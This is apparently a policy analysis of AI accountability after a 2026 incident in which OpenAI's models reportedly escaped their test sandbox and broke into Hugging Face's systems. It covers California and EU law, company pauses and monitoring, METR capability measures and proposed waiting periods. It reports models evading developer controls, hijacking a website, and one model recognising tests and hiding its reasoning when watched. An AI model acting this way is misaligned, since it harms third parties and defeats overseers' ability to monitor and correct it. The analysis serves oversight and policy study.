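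Pre-release rules are meant to make companies catch dangerous behaviour before it reaches the public. In this case, the testing itself exposed another company to that behaviour, and few existing duties applied.

| Duty | Did it apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: report a critical incident within 15 days | No, according to the state | Nobody died or was injured, and the models were in a test |
| SB 53: publish a report when releasing a model | No | OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved |
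| SB 53: follow a published framework and send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Probably, if the model was above the law's computing threshold | Both duties extend to internal use |
| EU AI Act: assess and reduce systemic risk | In part | Models used only for research are exempt, but another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was apparently already on the market |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | It takes effect in January 2027 |

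A deputy director of California's emergency office told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The attorney general has opened an investigation, which could still find a breach of some other duty. The European Commission could not yet fine anyone in July. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

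The public therefore learned about the incident because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. Anthropic and Meta reported similar breakouts soon afterwards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Voluntary disclosure is incomplete, however. In September Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not made public. Developers that have announced no incidents may have had none or may not have disclosed them.

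OpenAI let two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate within limits it set. Mission Local reports that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Their signed report was more independent than OpenAI's own account, but they could not look into the questions most relevant to the company's responsibility.

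A tougher law might have helped. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits, and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, believes it would have covered the incident. A yearly audit could easily have missed a flaw in one test environment, but an auditor might have asked why OpenAI's automated monitoring, which read the reasoning of models in most internal coding work, did not run on these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

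Legislators had a reason to exempt tests, since safety researchers deliberately provoke bad behaviour and a duty to report every instance would discourage them from looking for it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes a similar exemption in the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure. But tests can also damage other companies, and OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has proposed extending SB 53 to address this. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it asked the state to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could compromise a third party's confidential information. It also called for stronger security throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around their developer's own controls.

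### Pauses that no law required

OpenAI's response went well beyond its legal duties. In August it said it had paused some training of models meant for release and was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It began requiring automated monitoring of the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI said these changes had delayed its research at significant cost.

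A second incident led to the pause from 20 September to 1 October described earlier. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI said that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. It also introduced safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

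The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord in September. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing", according to AP. The administration had also drawn up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before wide release. It described the outline to a few technology companies in August but did not publish it, so outsiders can't check whether companies keep to its terms. In September, LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that more than two dozen advocates had asked to see the framework and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for a copy.

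Anthropic took the most expensive step that did not follow directly from an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei said the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

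Companies had several reasons to act at once, and the order of events helps to separate them. SB 53 had been in force for six months without leading OpenAI to monitor the tests that went wrong, but OpenAI was monitoring them within weeks of the incident. The incident therefore explains the change better than the law does. Publicity alone does not explain it well, because customers and journalists would not ordinarily see how a company monitors an internal test. OpenAI's engineers had learned that their models could defeat the company's own security, which was a reason to act even if nobody else found out.

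Public pressure was nevertheless intense. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and asked for answers by 1 October. On 4 September Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois called on the companies to negotiate a common pace of development and let third parties verify it (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). The antitrust suit came two weeks later and gave each company a reason to make its own promises rather than negotiate with the others.

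Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. Companies' statements about their own motives are weak evidence, and Anthropic had much to gain from looking careful. It had disclosed three intrusions by its models in July, it was answering the Commission's questions, and it had just sold shares to the public. But postponing a frontier model for six weeks costs a company money and could end its lead, so the delay is better evidence of real concern than a speech or a signature on a voluntary accord.

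Existing duties seem to have mainly affected what companies write, and incidents led them to change how they run their research. The prospect of stricter laws probably also had an effect. On 9 September OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. A company that has already paid for better monitoring loses little if the law makes its rivals pay for it too. OpenAI may also hope to influence the rules before someone less friendly writes them. It could have both motives and still be genuinely worried, and a law requiring all developers to monitor their tests would be useful whatever its motives.

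### From release to internal use

Rules that take effect at release can also extend the period in which a developer uses its best model internally, out of public view. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January and plans to release it in April. Until then, only its staff can use the model, mostly to write code and run experiments. If a new law requires three more months of testing before release, the release is safer, but customers wait until July while staff keep using the model. By then, the model may have spent six months helping to build its successor.

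*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the models a company uses in its research help determine what it releases and when. It identifies the unclear boundary between exempt research and regulated deployment as one of the main gaps in current rules. A company could keep calling a model a research project while hundreds of its engineers relied on it every day.

Public safety warnings also encourage developers to keep models internal. Virkkunen told dpa that a company which considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. A developer could follow that advice and still use the system itself. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. The reported reason was safety, not the cost of complying with any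 law, so this isn't evidence that release rules have already led companies to keep models internal. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Safeguards can also be weaker in internal tests than in public products. After the July incident, OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT, and found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around them. The company had built its strongest protections for its customer products, where a failure would bring complaints and lawsuits, and had not extended them to all its internal tests.

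The need for revenue limits this shift. Anthropic owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing and needs customers to pay for it, so it can't keep its best models to itself for long. Release rules are more likely to lengthen the period of internal use than to make it permanent. That could change if a model became so good at AI research that using it in-house was worth more than selling access to it.

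In California, the main check on that period is the summary of internal risk that large developers send to the state. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that a developer could understate the danger if no outsider can check its claims. But it argues that the incentive to mislead is weak, because the developer's published framework creates a written record that regulators can hold the company to if its claims later prove false. Zhu found that companies usually don't disclose every change to their frameworks, which weakens that argument.

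A duty that began when staff started using a model would close part of the gap, but it could still have missed the July incident. The main model was being tested at a stage before OpenAI's new review for staff use. A rule meant to prevent a repeat would have to apply as soon as a developer gives a capable model tools and a computer to use them on, which can happen during training.

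## The speed of accountability and the speed of AI development

OpenAI took five days to say publicly that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. Few other steps in AI accountability have been that quick. The table lists the main steps that have public dates. "Unfinished" means no outcome was public by the latest report, so the full delay will be longer.

The last column turns each delay into a rough amount of AI progress. METR, one of the research groups that investigated the break-in, measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they take a human expert. METR (2026) found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. The column shows how many doublings fit into each delay at those two rates.

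| Step | Dates | Time taken | Doublings of task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face reports the break-in; OpenAI says its models did it | 16 to 21 July 2026 | 5 days | 0 |
| The EU's AI Office questions developers and reviews their answers | 29 August to mid-October 2026 | 7 weeks, unfinished | 0.2–0.4 |
| Florida asks a judge to restrict OpenAI | 28 September to mid-November 2026 | 7 weeks, unfinished | 0.2–0.4 |
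| Someone hijacks a German website; Reuters connects OpenAI's agents to it | May to September 2026 | 4 months | 0.6–1 |
| Garcia sues Character.AI; a judge lets most of the case proceed | October 2024 to May 2025 | 7 months | 1–1.8 |
| The Midas Project accuses OpenAI of breaking SB 53 | February to December 2026 | 10 months, unfinished | 1.4–2.5 |
| A senator introduces SB 53; the law takes effect | January 2025 to January 2026 | 12 months | 1.7–3 |
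| Garcia sues; the companies agree to settle | October 2024 to January 2026 | 15 months | 2.1–3.8 |
| The Raines sue OpenAI; no jury has heard the case | August 2025 to December 2026 | 15 months, unfinished | 2.1–3.8 |
| California enacts SB 813; its scheme for designating auditors is due | September 2026 to January 2028 | 16 months | 2.3–4 |
| The European Commission proposes the AI Act; it can enforce the duties on general-purpose models | April 2021 to August 2026 | 63 months | 9–16 |

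The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, so they spent part of the five years catching up with a technology that arrived halfway through. California's SB 53 took 12 months, or almost two years counting from February 2024, when its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, was introduced.

Developers work on much shorter schedules. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* At that rate, it would finish about ten models during a lawsuit that took 15 months to settle. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), though all four belong to one family.

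### What the measure of progress leaves out

A model's "50% time horizon" is the length of task that METR predicts it will complete half the time. METR pays experts to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the experts' time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers.

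Work inside companies is messier than benchmark tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark projections with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own researchers' use of AI. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments for unclear tasks and faulty tools, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark estimates were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. METR already knew of part of this gap, because its experts start each task without an insider's context, and an insider might finish up to ten times faster. Naam adds that the length of tasks models could complete 80% of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts had implied.

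OpenAI's own numbers suggest faster progress at a lower level of reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could finish about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. Success rates varied a lot by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

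AI development may also be speeding up. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes their benchmark-based estimate of 1.9 times the old rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the pace has doubled, as much progress now happens during a 15-month lawsuit as used to happen in 30 months.

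METR attributes most of the recent acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers.

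### Why delay weakens each rule differently

Liability can deter a developer long before a court rules, provided the developer expects to still exist and to have to pay. In the worked example, a developer that is certain to pay, and whose investors expect 25% a year, has a reason to test if damages are due within about 4.9 years under strict liability or 7.2 years under negligence. A delay of 15 months, as in Garcia's case, would hardly reduce that incentive. A delay of seven years, the average length of mass lawsuits over medical devices, would remove it under strict liability and leave only a little under negligence.

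A developer may also doubt that it will ever have to pay a judgment. Suppose it sees a 15% chance each year (an invented figure) that it will fail, or that AI will change the world so much that the judgment no longer matters. The limits then fall to about 2.8 and 4.2 years. Some people in the field hold views of this kind. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, reports that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, moved his median date for AI that can fully automate AI research from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report. A manager who agrees with him has little reason to worry about a verdict in 2031.

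Other developers also learn less from slow verdicts. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT six months after the Raines sued over it, so a jury will judge a design the company has already dropped.

A testing rule depends less on courts and more on whether the tests still work. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, but had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the enlarged set "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models solved so much of it that it could barely distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A law passed in January that named this test would have needed amending by the spring. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities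 are improving rapidly*. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Evaluators are also short of time. A single time-horizon evaluation usually takes METR one to two weeks. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 for its pre-release evaluation. Anthropic could then edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. A duty to test and publish, like California's, permits such a release. A duty to show that a model is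 safe would forbid it, but someone would have to decide what evidence is enough.

Liability and testing rules based on past failures don't help if the first serious harm is irreversible, such as an engineered epidemic. Preventing such a harm depends on how much time there is between the first sign of danger and the harm itself. By OpenAI's account, its new monitoring would have given more than a day's warning of the Hugging Face break-in. Someone with the power to stop the model would have had to act within that time, whereas SB 53 generally allows 15 days to report an incident.

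### How much time a pause buys

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". He later proposed a waiting period during which a new frontier model may not help build its successor, which was specific enough for forecasters to model. The main estimates come from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

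| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
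| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

Delaying one training run slows AI development only a little because the delay happens once and the company's other research continues. A waiting period applies to each new model, so the delays add up. It still slows research much less than a full stop would, since staff can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls a 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate. He assumes six more generations of Claude before AI reaches the level that worries him, which would make 84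 days of waiting in total. The modelled delay is less than half that.

These estimates agree partly because they all come from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI will speed up AI research. Lifland stresses his figures are the middle of wide ranges. He also assumes the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could avoid some of the waiting by improving its models in small steps.

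Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but 126 days is only about a third of a year. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the campaign group Irreplaceable, told AP that halting frontier development would give Congress time to craft good legislation, but 126 days would not be enough to write a law either. Even SB 53 took a year, and it largely copied what companies already did.

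The wait would be more useful for testing. Sixty days include about 43 working days, roughly four times what METR had with Opus 5.5. An outside team could run its tests, investigate odd results and repeat the tests before the developer put the model to work on its successor. That benefit does not depend on the forecasts, but the law would have to give evaluators access during the wait.

Longer delays risk letting rivals catch up. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, and therefore an agreement with China.

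### Proposals for faster accountability

A government can already act quickly by emergency order. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to ban Anthropic's Claude Fable. The podcaster Shapira, in *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, welcomed the precedent but called the reasons for the ban boneheaded. His co-panellist Prakash Narayanan worried that such unstructured action looks selective and makes companies mistrust the government. The AI Futures Project believes that Washington could already require companies to slow down, with little preparation.

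A statute could set out who decides and on what evidence, but it can also create a bottleneck. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi points out that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, gave enforcement to one under secretary of commerce and permanently overrode state laws, so nobody else could enforce it if that official did not want to. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam similarly complains that Amodei's plan covers aligning AI at length but does not address the officials who could switch it off. Both objections support giving more than one body the power to act.

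Preparation would also make an emergency order less crude. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan argue that the government should now build the ability to slow AI research, choosing steps with few drawbacks if the danger proves exaggerated. In November, House members from both parties formed a caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen, according to Lau and colleagues. The caucus can inform Congress but cannot give orders to companies.

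**Court injunctions.** American judges can issue a temporary restraining order within days if harm is imminent, but Florida's broader request was still undecided after seven weeks. A judge can act quickly on evidence such as a saved conversation with a teenager, but would need months of expert testimony to decide whether an unreleased model is dangerous, and the developer holds most of the facts about it.

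**Penalties for near misses.** A fine for a dangerous event that hurt nobody could come well before any lawsuit, because the regulator would not have to prove an injury or put a price on it. Whether a model left its test environment, for example, is often a yes-or-no question. But such a fine would also give developers another reason not to look for danger. American aviation handles this problem by generally waiving the penalty for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential programme run by NASA. An AI law could waive the fine for developers that report an event within days and impose a large one if an outsider finds it first. The hijacked German website would have been a good test of such a rule.

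Legislators could make a threshold update automatically, for example by covering any model that matches the best model from a year earlier. SB 53's fixed count of computing operations has become outdated. But a moving threshold needs a measure that stays usable, and METR's has repeatedly reached its limit. The measure also needs to be outside developers' control, whereas Anthropic tracks its progress with its own version of a public index. Supporters of open-weight models already object to the FRONTIER Act because a regulator could move its thresholds. A waiting period avoids part of the problem because it restarts with each new model and doesn't require anyone to list the dangers in advance.

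**AI systems as evaluators.** METR's testing takes one to two weeks, though its roughly one thousand runs could in theory be finished in a day. Most of the time is spent setting up access, repairing broken tasks and having people check whether the model cheated. AI already helps flag suspected cheating, and OpenAI's figures suggest that agents are good at monitoring long runs, so they could probably shorten the process. They are worse at deciding what to test. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. A regulator would also have to worry about relying on a model from the company under examination, or on one with the same blind spots.

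Anthropic has said it will give six staff from the evaluator METR "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. Because they will already be there, they won't have to negotiate access for each new model, which removes one of the slowest steps. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) notes that this access is still at the company's discretion, unlike that of bank examiners. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier developers to give evaluators this kind of access, and Lifland's group agrees.

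### Whether accountability can keep pace

The optimistic argument is that accountability can keep up with AI development. Some of the harms now in court do not depend on how capable a model is. A chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts is dangerous whether it can complete a two-hour programming task or a two-day one, so a ruling about an old model can still guide the makers of a new one. Developers that expect to pay damages will respond years before a verdict. Writing a law is slow, but it only has to happen once, and the European Commission used its new powers within a month. Naam's figures also suggest that there is more time than the benchmarks imply, and METR's new tasks show that models are still much weaker at judgment than at coding.

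This argument holds for ordinary injuries. It would also hold for more dangerous models if the law placed evaluators inside companies and required a waiting period before new models are released, but neither measure is in force.

The pessimistic argument is about models that companies use to build other models. In late 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. California's scheme for designating auditors is not due until January 2028. thezvi, who is also alarmed, thinks some people overreacted to METR's report and puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 below 50%. Even so, a plan should not depend on the forecasters being wrong. Meanwhile, models are reaching the top of the range that tests can measure, and they recognise when they are being tested. A waiting period provides only a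 few months, while the quickest state law took twelve.

The pessimistic argument is stronger for harm that cannot be undone, because a single late response is enough to allow it. The chance of a late response depends on how fast AI is accelerating its own development, and Anthropic redacted much of the best evidence about that. OpenAI, which has published monthly figures on its own research, thinks the law should require every lab to track and report such indicators. A reporting requirement would take less time to set up than an audit scheme, and a regulator could see the confidential parts of the reports without showing them to competitors.
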